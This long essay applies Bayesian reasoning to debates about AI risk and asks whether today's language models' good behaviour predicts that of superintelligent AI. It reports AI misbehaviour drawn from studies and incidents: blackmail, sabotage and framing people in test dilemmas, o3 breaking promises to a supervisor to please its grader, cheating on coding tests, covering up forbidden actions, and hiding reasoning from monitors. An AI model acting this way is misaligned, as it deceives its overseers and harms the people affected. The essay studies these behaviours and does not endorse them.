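The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation. Predictions follow from several hypotheses together, and when a prediction fails, "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed". The philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point to all beliefs, and philosophers now call it the Duhem–Quine problem.

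Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, uses two planets to show that a failed prediction can be the fault of either a theory or an assumption used with it. Uranus did not move quite as Newton's theory implied. In 1845, Le Verrier and Adams kept the theory and gave up the assumption that astronomers knew of all the planets, and a year later observers found Neptune. Le Verrier then explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit the same way, with a planet he called Vulcan, but Vulcan did not exist and the error was in Newton's theory.

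The philosopher Imre Lakatos described scientists as protecting a "hard core" of claims by changing a "protective belt" of assumptions around it. He approved of such changes if they led to new predictions and some of these came true. But Mayo (1996) points out in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* that Lakatos conceded people can defend any hard core in this way. His account therefore doesn't determine how confident someone should remain in the core after an assumption fails, whereas Bayes' rule does if they can supply the probabilities.

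Suppose a pessimist is 60% confident in her core claim, that superintelligent AI will by default have goals harmful to humans. Her auxiliary assumption is that advanced AI will be a designed agent. She thinks this is 90% likely if the core claim is true and 80% likely if it is false. Out of 100 equally likely futures, she expects:

| | Designed agent | Something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core claim true | 54 | 6 | 60 |
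| Core claim false | 32 | 8 | 40 |

Advanced AI then turns out to be something else, which leaves only 14 futures. The core claim is true in 6 of them, so its probability falls to about 43%. This assumes that nothing else distinguishes the remaining futures. If AI came from text predictors in only one of the 6 futures where the claim is true but in two of the 8 where it is false, learning that it came from text predictors would lower the claim's probability to 33%.

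Now suppose she had thought a designed agent 90% likely whether or not the core claim was true. The "something else" column would contain 6 and 4, so the core claim would stay at 60% even though her assumption had failed just as completely.

The result is sensitive to small differences between the two conditional probabilities, because it depends on how likely the assumption was to fail. Probabilities of 90% and 80% imply chances of failure of 10% and 20%, and that factor of two is one bit of evidence.

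| Chance of a designed agent if the core claim is true | If it is false | Core claim after the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 23% |
| 90% | 80% | 43% |
| 90% | 90% | 60% |
| 80% | 90% | 75% |

The pessimist's 43% is the probability she would have given her core claim beforehand if asked to suppose that AI would not arrive as a designed agent. Yudkowsky maintains that the route to AI was never a premise of his argument, which in effect means that this supposition would not have changed his own probability.

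It is also unclear how much of the assumption has failed. Developers did not write goals into language models by hand, but they did turn the models into agents. Someone who feared badly written goals has lost more of her original argument than someone who feared any capable system that pursues long projects.

### When only the combination fails

Sometimes the evidence shows that the core claim and the assumption can't both be true, without showing which is false. For example, suppose the two together implied that there would be a serious accident by 2025, and there was none. The 54 futures in which both are true are then ruled out. The core claim is true in only 6 of the remaining 46, so its probability falls to 13%.

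Michael Strevens gives a formula for this situation, which Gershman uses to study why people's beliefs survive contrary evidence. With h for the core claim, a for the assumption and d for the evidence, it is

P(h | d) = P(h) × [1 − P(a | h)] / [1 − P(a | h) × P(h)]

A strong prior protects the core claim. If the pessimist had been 90% confident in it and 60% confident in the assumption, the same evidence would have lowered their confidence in the core claim only to 78%. Gershman stresses that someone who reasons this way need not be protecting a favourite belief, because the result follows from ordinary probability.

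Applying this formula to the surprise of language models would exaggerate how much credit the worldview loses. Everyone can see how developers built these systems, so the evidence also rules out the 32 futures in which AI is a designed agent and the core claim is false. The formula is better suited to predictions about harm than to predictions about how AI would be built.

It also assumes that the evidence was equally probable in all the remaining cases. A pessimist could meet this condition too easily by choosing a new assumption afterward to fit what happened, such as "advanced AI will be a text predictor that acquires alien goals in training". In Gershman's account, an "ad hoc" assumption like this has a low prior and a high likelihood, and Bayes' rule allows it. But she can't give it more prior probability than she had left for alternatives to a designed agent. In the first table, those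 alternatives share 6 futures if the core claim is true.

### Newton, Marx and the importance of rivals

Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, applies this reasoning to a dispute about the moon, whose motion seemed to be speeding up. The mathematician Laplace calculated that Newton's theory explained the effect, and astronomers hailed this as a triumph. Adams later found an error in the calculation, so the same observations now conflicted with the theory. Astronomers treated the conflict as a minor embarrassment.

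Dorling thinks this was reasonable, even though it looks like dogmatism. To get a prediction from Newton's theory, astronomers also had to assume that nothing, such as friction from the tides, was changing the earth's rotation enough to matter. Dorling supposes that a typical astronomer gave the theory a probability of 90% and the assumption 60%, and thought that only about 2% of the theory's rivals, weighted by their probability, would produce an effect like the one observed. After the correction, the probability of Newton's theory falls to 89.7% and that of the assumption to 0.3%.

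Newton's theory survives mainly because nearly all of its rivals predicted the moon's motion just as badly. The theory also started out more probable than the assumption, but Dorling shows that this is not the main reason. Even if the astronomer had been 99% sure of the assumption, its probability would have fallen to 16.5%, while the theory's would have fallen only to 75%.

Dorling contrasts this with Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would decline in the long run under capitalism. Living standards rose, and almost every rival theory had implied that they would. A Marxist could also give up an auxiliary assumption, such as one about how much power workers have, but the theory would still lose a lot of credit.

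The route AI took is closer to the case of the moon, since hardly any worldview gave it much probability. Pessimists do worse on Barnett's narrower point, that AI would do what its users meant long before it was superintelligent. Drexler had expected something like that, so a pessimist who gave it little probability loses credit to him, though far less than Marx lost to nearly everyone.

Philosophers have been more impressed by the mathematics in Dorling's argument than by the history. Hartmann (2024), in *The Bayesian Research Programme in the Methodology of Science*, doubts that the argument would have won over Lakatos, and recalls that Mayo called it "Dorling's Homework Problem". The criticism has some force, because anyone who knows how a dispute ended can look for probabilities that make the winners seem reasonable. Dorling accepts that we can only guess how past scientists would have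 bet, but argues that the conclusion should survive any reasonable change in the guesses. It does in the moon example. The pessimist's example fails this test because the final probability of her core claim ranges from 23% to 75%, depending on conditional probabilities that few people wrote down and nobody can now check.

### Likelihoods chosen after the event

People who argue about language models usually say how likely a theory made an outcome only after they have seen the outcome. In one online exchange, a participant argued that if human goals were as hard to specify as pessimists had thought, GPT-4 should have been extremely difficult to make helpful. GPT-4 was helpful, so the participant concluded that the pessimists' theory had lost credit. An opponent replied that they had always expected AI to look great until it suddenly didn't. Another said that if someone had described GPT-4's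 training to them in 2019, they would have predicted its behaviour correctly.

All three may be sincere, but each already knew the result when describing what the pessimists' theory implied. Suppose helpful chatbots had a probability of 60% under an optimistic worldview. A critic of the pessimistic worldview says they had a probability of 10% under it, while a defender says 60%. If the two worldviews start at even odds, the pessimistic one falls to 14% using the critic's figure and stays at 50% using the defender's. One forum writer's estimate that current models' behaviour provides about one bit of evidence also depends on a judgement of this kind.

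A worldview that is compatible with anything that might happen before a catastrophe must spread its probability over all those possibilities. If there are ten, each might get 10%. A rival that gives 60% to one possibility and splits the remaining 40% evenly among the other nine gains 2.6 bits on the vague worldview if the favored possibility occurs, and loses about 1.2 bits if another does. The vague worldview gets the same low score whatever happens, so over many events a more specific theory that is usually right will overtake it.

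One reply in the same exchange was that a theory of good moves in Go should not lose credit for being a poor guide to chess. By analogy, the older arguments were about superintelligence and were no use for understanding chatbots. This reply is fair if the person making it is consistent. She can take her short-term expectations from the same ordinary view of technology as everyone else, so that she neither gains nor loses credit against her rivals on short-term events. But then she can't count it as confirmation of her theory when a chatbot lies or threatens someone.

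### Scoring forecasts made in advance

These arguments would be unnecessary if people had stated their probabilities beforehand. A scoring rule could then turn each forecast and its outcome into a number, without anyone having to interpret a worldview. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster's score is log₂(p), where p is the probability they gave to what happened. Yudkowsky's and Christiano's forecasts about the Mathematical Olympiad score −2.6 and −3.6. The difference between two forecasters' scores is the evidence, in bits, favoring one over the other, and forecasters can add up their scores over many questions.

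Good scoring rules also reward honesty. The Brier score, for example, is a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes an event is 30% likely expects a penalty of 0.21 if she reports 30%, 0.25 if she reports 50%, and 0.30 if she reports 0%.

Since the forecasts have dates, nobody can improve them with hindsight. Scoring them can also give people credit for expecting a surprise. For example, two forecasters in 2010 might each have divided their probability among designed agents, narrow services and "other", with the first giving "other" 30% and the second giving it 2%. If the judges decided that language models belonged under "other", the first forecaster would score 3.9 bits higher than the second without having thought of them.

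A good forecasting score on one subject, such as the pace of progress, need not mean a good score on another. A forecasting question helps with the dispute over danger only if the two sides' views about danger lead them to different answers. Forecasts with deadlines also tend to cover questions that will be settled soon, and a pessimist may have nothing distinctive to predict about the next two years.

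### Evidence that was already expected

A person can also check her beliefs before any evidence arrives. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses how to do this in the 2023 essay "Predictable updating about AI risk". He had noticed that people became much more worried about AI whenever an impressive new model came out, including people who had fully expected such models. His rule is that expected evidence should already be reflected in one's beliefs. In symbols,

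P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

In his example, a person thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6, then unreleased, will be frighteningly clever. If it is, she will put the risk of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Her estimate today should therefore be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. She can be fairly confident that her estimate will go up, because the likely 8-point rise is balanced by a 20% chance of a 32-point fall.

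The rule also limits how far she can expect her probability to move. She should see at most a 1-in-x chance that her probability will ever be x times as high. Someone who puts the risk at 1% should think it at most 10% likely that she will ever put it at 10%. Likewise, someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 99.99% should think it at most 1% likely that she will ever drop to 99%.

Carlsmith thinks he broke the rule himself. In a 2021 report, he gave a 65% chance that developers would build advanced, agentic AI by 2070, and a 5% chance of catastrophe by then. These figures implied that he would put the risk at only about 8% once he knew such systems were coming. When he imagined facing machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he realised he would be far more frightened than that. He soon more than doubled his estimate.

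The pessimist with the 60% core claim can use the same rule to test whether the route was irrelevant to her. If learning that AI was not a designed agent would lower her credence to 43%, learning that it was one would have raised it to 54/86, or 63%. If she says instead that language models change nothing, then the arrival of a designed agent should have changed nothing either. She can ask herself whether she would have felt vindicated if one had arrived. Carlsmith once overheard someone worried about AI offer to accept "empirical arguments for concern, but only a priori arguments for comfort", and he points out that evidence does not work that way.

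The rule is less useful for an event nobody had considered, because nobody had given it a probability that could be included in the average. Carlsmith also warns against clinging to old numbers for the sake of consistency. If an earlier estimate was careless, it is better to say "oops" and replace it than to calculate how much one is allowed to change it.

His waterfall example, which he credits to Katja Grace, helps to separate two surprises that people often confuse. A boater thinks it 80% likely that there is a waterfall two miles ahead, and 10% likely that a waterfall there would kill her, so her risk of death is 8%. If there were no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead would say so. She reaches that point and finds no sign, so her risk rises to 10%. She has learned that the waterfall exists, but nothing about its size. ChatGPT similarly convinced many people that advanced AI was closer than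 they had thought, and that alone could reasonably make them more worried. Whether AI built in this way is more or less dangerous than AI built in another way is a separate question.

### When every worldview did badly

In the first of the three opening cases, an event had a probability of 2% under both worldviews, so the odds between them stayed even. Yet it would be strange to ignore an event that was so unlikely under both. Some statisticians think Bayes' rule should be supplemented with another kind of reasoning in such cases.

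*An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics* (Box, 1982) distinguishes estimation from criticism. In estimation, a scientist assumes a model and uses data to work out its unknown quantities, which Bayes' rule does very well. In criticism, she asks whether the model could plausibly have produced the data at all. To find out, she calculates how probable each possible result was under the model before she saw the data, and then checks where the actual result falls among them. She can't use the posterior distribution for this, because every probability in it assumes the model is right.

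In Box's example, a scientist is about to run ten trials. She expects about 20% of them to succeed, and holds this view about as firmly as if she had already seen 20 trials. If three succeed, the result gives her no reason to doubt her assumptions, because they implied a 49% chance of a result at least that improbable. If eight succeed, the corresponding chance is only 0.13%. Bayes' rule would raise her estimate of the success rate to 40% without indicating a problem, but checking how improbable the result was suggests that she should look for a mistake in her assumptions. *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism* (Bailey and Box, 1980) therefore recommends drawing conclusions from a posterior only after checks like this have failed to discredit the model.

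Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, make model checks central to their account of how statisticians learn. They point out that updating on a list of false models tends to favour whichever best approximates the data, even though that model may still fit poorly. Checks are meant to show how a model fails so that statisticians can build a better one.

They describe an example from their research on income and voting in the United States. Their first model assumed that income had the same effect on people's votes in every state, but when they plotted its results against the survey data, the two did not match. They then let the effect vary by state and found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They had rejected the first model before they had another to compare it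 with. Similarly, by around 1900 several observations had made it clear to physicists that something was wrong with Newtonian physics, although relativity and quantum mechanics did not yet exist.

Many Bayesians reply that a person who suspects her list of models is incomplete should add the missing ones and update using the longer list. Gelman and Shalizi answer that nobody can list every model that might be right. In practice both sides end up with a longer list, but they disagree about whether she may distrust the old list before she knows what to add. Gelman and Shalizi have the better case that she may. The food inspector whose five dishes all tested positive had good reason to doubt both of her hypotheses before she thought of contaminated test strips.

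A low probability for what happened is suspicious mainly when a worldview gave some other outcome a much higher one. If there were 50 possible routes to advanced AI, each with a probability of 2%, one of them had to happen and there would be nothing to explain. But if a worldview gave 90% to designed agents and 2% to text predictors, the low probability is a sign of trouble. The surprise is therefore a much bigger problem for people who were confident of a particular route than for people who had no firm expectation. This check is rougher than it is in statistics, because there is only one history of AI to compare with the worldviews, and few worldviews came with probabilities for the alternatives.

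We can still see where the older picture went wrong. General abilities came largely from imitating human writing, and AI could follow ordinary instructions long before it could match people at science. A pessimist who takes this seriously would rebuild her assumptions about where an AI's abilities and goals come from, then check whether her core claim still follows. It may well follow, perhaps for a different reason, as Yudkowsky and Byrnes both argue. But she can't simply transfer her old confidence to the new argument, because some of it may have come from the assumptions she has replaced.

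### What people would need to have written down

To put numbers on this, we would need a document dated before language models succeeded that lists the ways advanced AI might arise, with a probability for each and for "other", and gives the risk of catastrophe in each case. The risk in each case matters most, because it shows directly how the author's view of the danger should change once the route is known. We would also need answers to the same questions from people with rival worldviews, since a worldview loses credit only relative to its rivals.

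The surviving records contain only fragments of this. In 2016 Christiano gave a probability that general AI would come from known methods, but he did not divide it between text prediction and reinforcement learning. Carlsmith's report gives one probability for the arrival of advanced AI and another for catastrophe, which is the right structure, but it dates from 2021, after GPT-3, and neither probability distinguishes between routes. For most of the earlier literature, anyone who wants likelihoods has to infer them from essays that were not written to provide them.

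People can still keep such a record for the next surprise. For example, a pessimist who shares Byrnes's expectations might write down a 30% chance that another kind of AI will replace language models before anyone builds superintelligence. She might put the risk of catastrophe at 80% if that happens and 40% if it doesn't, so her overall estimate today would be 52%. If language models then turned out to be the route to superintelligence, she would have to lower her estimate to 40%, unless she had also learned something else.

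## Whether today's language models tell us about more powerful AI

The leading language models behave fairly well most of the time. How much this should reassure us about superintelligence depends on why they behave well and whether that reason will still apply when AI is far more capable. Some pessimists reply that their argument does not apply to present models. But superintelligence may come from further training of language models, so anyone estimating the danger needs a view on how that training will change the models.

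### Three hypotheses about good behaviour

Most of the disagreement is between three hypotheses:

- Persistence: a network learns human-like characters from text, later training picks out a decent one, and that character lasts as the AI becomes more capable.
- Shallowness: training produces good behaviour in situations that developers can check, but not the motives that would sustain it elsewhere. The behaviour will fail when an AI can escape oversight or faces choices unlike any in its training.
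- Replacement: the model starts with a human-like character, but reinforcement learning gradually replaces it with reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model works out what its grader, the process that scores its outputs, will reward, and does that.

The optimists who expect alignment by default rely on persistence. Yudkowsky's comparison of a language model to an actor implies shallowness. Byrnes uses a version of replacement when he claims that models should become less trustworthy as developers rely more on reinforcement learning.

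| Situation | Persistence | Shallowness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | Good behaviour | Good behaviour | Good behaviour |
| Situations unlike those in training | Mostly good behaviour | Frequent failures | Whatever the model thinks a grader would reward |
| After much more reinforcement learning | Little change | No definite prediction | More reward-seeking |
| No effective oversight | Good behaviour | Bad behaviour | Unpredictable, with no grader to please |

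All three predict good behaviour in ordinary conversation, so everyday experience with chatbots has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that sees how to cheat on a programming task by hardcoding the test results. It reasons that a grader would probably catch this, so it does the task properly. Its developers would see the behaviour they had hoped for.

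A single model could also fit more than one hypothesis. For example, it might rely on a friendly character in conversation but think about graders when it writes code, because developers apply the most reinforcement learning to coding.

### How far a good character spreads

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues published an experiment that suggests models have something like a character. They trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The resulting model gave malicious answers to about 20% of selected questions unrelated to code. It said, for example, that AI should enslave humans. When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a class, the effect almost disappeared.

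The usual explanation of this "emergent misalignment" is that the examples made the network more likely to play the kind of malicious character often found in human writing. Other researchers have found that a few good examples can reverse the change.

This result counts against the idea that present models have alien goals, because the model misbehaved like a cartoon villain. But all three hypotheses allow that a model starts with human-like characters, so the result does little to show which is right. It may slightly favour shallowness over persistence, because if a few thousand examples can overturn a character and a few more can restore it, the character will last only if developers keep pushing it in the right direction.

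Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested how far good behaviour spreads from the examples that teach it. They placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could reach a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. It did something of this kind 22% of the time. They then compared several kinds of further training:

| Training data | Rate of misbehaviour |
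|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its values | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind, 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own, 3 million tokens | About the same as the larger set |

The advice data is the most informative. In those conversations the user faces the dilemma and the model only comments on it, whereas in the test the model has to act. Training on the advice still worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that closely resembled the test, and it produced the best overall score on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. When the researchers left out the final step, in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution, the rate was 19%. The reasons the advice gave seem to have mattered a great deal.

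Kutasov and colleagues think the original misbehaviour came from gaps in safety training, which had taught Claude to behave well in conversation but not when it worked alone with software tools. When working alone, it apparently treated the dilemma as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in fiction. In one dilemma, it misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although few if any of the stories were about blackmail.

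Persistence predicts that a lesson about character will spread from advice to action. If this result was 60% likely under persistence and 30% likely under shallowness, it is one bit of evidence for persistence. These figures are guesses, and one bit may be too high. The researchers tried many variants of their data and describe this as one of the most important parts of the work, so they chose the advice data partly after seeing the results.

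Some of their other findings fit better with the view that models take on their trained character only shallowly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on artificial dilemmas like those in the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Models also gave different answers to "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?", which suggests that they had not fully taken on the character.

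*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) gives a less hopeful summary of experience at the same company. Jack Lindsey, whose team studies what happens inside Anthropic's models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The note lists real incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

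Lindsey's summary is a judgement without numbers, but it is less likely than a successful experiment to reflect only the best of many attempts. One might think the summary twice as likely under shallowness as under persistence, which would cancel the one bit of evidence for persistence from the advice data. The summary and the advice data are compatible, since the effects of advice that explains its reasons might spread widely while those of most other training do not.

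### What reinforcement learning adds

Kutasov and colleagues found that their gains survived reinforcement learning. But that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it was the kind most likely to preserve the gains. Replacement is about training that rewards success at coding, mathematics and other tasks.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied that kind. They worked at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and at OpenAI, and they had versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in one long run of reinforcement learning, without safety training. They wanted to know whether a model cares more about what its grader rewards or about what its users and developers want. Since the two usually coincide, they used a method with three steps:

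1. They made two copies of the model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other learned the reverse.
2. They gave both copies a programming task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the task only by using it.
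3. They compared how often each copy broke its promise.

The researchers trained the beliefs into the model instead of stating them in its instructions, because a capable model might recognise a statement about graders there as a test. They described two authorities because a model that learns only what the grader likes may assume that users like it too.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty |
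|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief about the grader roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late version's odds by about 68. The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw the documents, so they hadn't made it dishonest. They showed that it would usually keep its word if it believed the grader rewarded honesty and OpenAI's leaders did not.

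The researchers found a similar pattern when the temptation was to falsify reports. They also tested harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, across 14 sets of coding tasks. Over the run, the model sided increasingly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented European law. This increase was clear in some sets of tasks and uncertain in others. The model's preferences among the other three changed much less, so it had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

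They checked the method on versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that they had trained to favour a known authority, and the method usually identified that authority. They also applied it to a version that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. On one choice of style, the average shift towards the grader was 86 percentage points in the cheating version and 33 in the original. For another open model, Kimi K2.5, the figures were 15 and 2.

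If the rise during o3's training was 80% likely under replacement and 25% likely under persistence, it favors replacement by about 3 to 1, or a little over 1.5 bits. A defender of persistence can reply that these versions of o3 had no safety training, so there was less of a good character to persist. That might raise the probability of the rise under persistence to 50%, which would reduce the evidence for replacement to about two-thirds of a bit. Under shallowness, the probability of the rise is somewhere between those under persistence and replacement. A model that keeps promises only when it expects a reward is behaving well for a shallow reason, but the shallowness hypothesis did not specifically predict a rise during training.

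The rise may not occur in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This favours persistence a little, though less if Olmo's developers used much less reinforcement learning than OpenAI did.

Models that did receive training in good character also show signs of reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's measurements of two of its models. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the network's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the instructions did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders increased during training, and suppressing the network's internal representation of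 the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. This is weaker evidence for replacement than the broken promises, because a model can think about a grader without siding with it against developers. But it suggests that a good character doesn't prevent the first step, which is thinking about the grader.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research and co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for explaining why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. The framework separates the training pressures that make a trait more common, so that researchers can measure them instead of arguing about them. It predicts that if developers use more varied tasks with the same amount of computation, training will favour strategies that work on all of them, such as seeking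 reward.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose there are 1,000 training episodes, and each success raises the odds of the habit that produced it by 1%. If the episodes are all alike, a narrow trick that works on them can gain as much as the general habit of asking what the grader wants. If developers spread the episodes evenly over 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind can succeed just ten times, which raises its odds by about 10%. The general habit can still succeed 1,000 times, which would multiply its odds by about 21,000.

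*Physics of RL*, an earlier post, reaches a similar result with a toy model. In that model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability of reward-seeking requires variety to grow by roughly a constant factor.

These models show how reward-seeking could replace a good character, but trying to do what the user wants is also a general habit. Varied training should help it in the same way, and Kutasov and colleagues found that more varied safety training improved behaviour faster. The two habits lead to different behaviour when a grader rewards something nobody intended. If a good character starts out 1,000 times as probable as reward-seeking, reward-seeking catches up once its relative probability has doubled about ten times, and grading mistakes can cause those doublings. In this simple picture, a strong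 character would delay replacement, but developers would need accurate graders to prevent it.

Reinforcement learning can also strengthen good traits directly. OpenAI researchers trained models on realistic scenarios that rewarded truthfulness, acceptance of correction and similar traits, and behaviour improved on many other tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on one small open model but found much weaker effects on others. They suspect that their training data was not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve. So replacement is more plausible when training rewards success using imperfect graders than for reinforcement learning in general.

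### Whether people already expected this

In one forum discussion, a participant was puzzled that people who had long worked on AI safety were becoming optimistic because training on human feedback worked. They said it had been obvious three years earlier that this training would work, or seem to work, for quite a while, and that they had therefore already taken its continued success into account. In their view, the danger was always that models would later pretend to be aligned, or that the goals they had learned would lead to bad results when pursued to an extreme.

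Another participant answered that some things had gone better than expected. Claude Opus 3, a 2024 model, seemed to care about human values in situations far from its training, including in ways its developers had not intended. When models cheated, they mostly did so in recognisable ways, such as flattering people or looking for the grading script. They had not started to reason in a private code. Good behaviour had largely survived the change from models that answered immediately to models that reasoned at length. This participant thought the core problems were still unsolved and the situation "unreasonably dangerous", and put the total at about one bit of evidence.

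One bit of evidence against the pessimistic view would lower someone's confidence in it from 90% to 82%. By Carlsmith's rule about expected evidence, the right amount depends on how likely pessimists had thought this success was. If the optimistic view made continued success certain, a pessimist who had thought it 90% likely should count it as only about 0.15 bits, while one who had thought it 50% likely should count it as a full bit. When asked about this, the participant who had started the discussion said they had given failure at present capabilities a probability above zero but hadn't written down any figures. They still thought others were changing their minds too much.

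A third participant objected to the examples. Microsoft's Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023, GPT-4o had flattered them excessively in 2025, and Gemini 3 had insisted that it wasn't 2025. This person saw emergent misalignment as just the kind of thing to expect from training that nobody understands. That is a fair general expectation, but it is vague, so it earns less credit than a theory that had predicted models would act like cartoon villains.

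One participant went furthest, replying that the last three years had taught people more about intelligence than any earlier period. If someone's model of AI had barely changed, the participant asked, "what was your model even doing?" That model would have had to predict, among other things, that cheating would increase, that language models would not hide messages in their written reasoning, and that human-like characters would matter more than a general drive for power. The participant argued that people should have changed their minds about a lot, without saying that they should have become more optimistic.

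This reply is persuasive about models of how AI works, and few people could claim to have predicted the whole list. But someone could learn a great deal about how training shapes behaviour and still have the same estimate of the probability of catastrophe if the favourable and unfavourable discoveries balanced, though they would need to be able to name those discoveries.

### Whether a learned character would survive superintelligence

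*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that present models behave well because they imitate a decent character, but argues that this will not carry over to superintelligence. Human writing contains no examples of a real superintelligence, so a model would have to extrapolate what a superintelligent Claude would do. It would have concepts no human has ever had, and it could not learn from that writing how a kind person would feel about them. People also develop their values through a process very different from training on many mathematics and programming problems. The essay concludes that the model's values would differ from human values, and that even a modest difference would be disastrous.

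One commenter answered that a model will never suddenly discover it is superintelligent and have to guess how to behave, because developers shape its motives throughout training and those motives should mostly continue. The commenter worried that training might reward a character that only displays virtue, or one that hides its resentment of its work. Such a character could change its behaviour once it had power, though its motives would have been bad all along. Another commenter pointed out that people who became superintelligent would have no example to follow either. A third suggested using models of about human ability to do alignment research, so that nobody has to rely on a learned character in much more capable models.

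The continuity argument is a good reply to the idea of a sudden guess. It is a weaker reply to the essay's point about new concepts, because a person's motives can stay the same while their judgements about unfamiliar questions go wrong. Developers may be able to avoid that problem for a time if they can get enough help from models at about human level.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has argued that the hard part is still ahead. He thinks current models are quite well aligned, but that developers have so far faced the easy version of each problem:

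- People can still check most of what models do. They will find it much harder to supervise a system that understands its work better than they do.
- The bad characters that have appeared so far are easy to recognise. A far more capable one might not be.
- Developers will increasingly train models to pursue goals over long periods, in settings where gaining resources and avoiding interference are rewarding. Any model that scores well will have to do those things, however pleasant it was at the start.

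He also worries that a misaligned model could help design its successor and give it the wrong goals, even if the model could never seize power itself. He gives each of his scenarios a probability below 50% and thinks it quite plausible that things will work out.

A critic replied with the optimists' plan to have each well-behaved model help train a successor only slightly more capable than itself. Hubinger agreed that this is the main hope, but said that AI is improving exponentially, so the gap between successive models keeps growing. Another critic questioned whether the gap is growing. The length of task that AI can complete is growing exponentially, but on scales based on how often one model beats another, progress looks roughly linear and the gap stays about the same. Neither measure settles whether the plan would work, because that depends on how often a weaker model, together with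 people, can detect a stronger model's faults. Researchers can measure that directly for each new generation.

Joe Carlsmith, who now also works at Anthropic, gave a talk in December 2025 on how human-like an AI's motives need to be. He was responding to the claim in Yudkowsky and Soares's book that training produces alien minds. He thinks the book's comparison with evolution is weak at one point. Evolution could not have made early humans care directly about genetic fitness because they had no concept of it, but a language model learns concepts such as honesty and harm from text before developers begin to shape its motives.

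He still finds it plausible that AI will be somewhat alien. He quoted a model's private reasoning during a test, which kept breaking off into phrases like "they parted illusions", and said it did not inspire trust. But he thought people who worry more because of such cases should also worry less when models are straightforward and kind. He also noted that no model had yet reasoned that it was an alien with different values and should therefore take over. Models seem to be getting capable enough to think of this, so the fact that none has is some evidence against the view that AI will be alien.

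That evidence is becoming weaker. OpenAI reports that models' awareness that they are being tested has already affected the results of alignment tests. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Clean test results and harmless written reasoning are therefore more likely than before under all three hypotheses.

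Carlsmith's more important argument is that alien motives need not be catastrophic. An image classifier can mistake an altered picture of a gorilla for a school bus, which no person would do, and still work well on ordinary new pictures. Similarly, an AI might behave strangely in some situations without seeking power in the ones that matter. The book's argument assumes that any flaw in an AI's values is fatal. Carlsmith thinks this is true of an AI that rules the world according to those values, but not of one that follows instructions and refuses to do certain things, such as resist shutdown.

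A questioner replied that capable AI will search through enormous numbers of possible actions, and that such a search is good at finding the rare cases where a rule fails. Carlsmith agreed that this is one of the better reasons to worry. He hopes an AI that rejects dishonest actions will be safer than one that tries to maximise honesty, because it would have less reason to look for strange extremes. He also doesn't think human-like motives would guarantee safety, because a person in an AI's position might strongly object to it.

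If Carlsmith is right, the strongest form of persistence could be false without leading to disaster. An AI could become less human in character as it grew more capable and still be safe, as long as it kept a few firm refusals. Replacement would threaten those refusals most directly, because a reward-seeking model keeps them only while it expects a grader to reward them.

### Results that would separate the hypotheses

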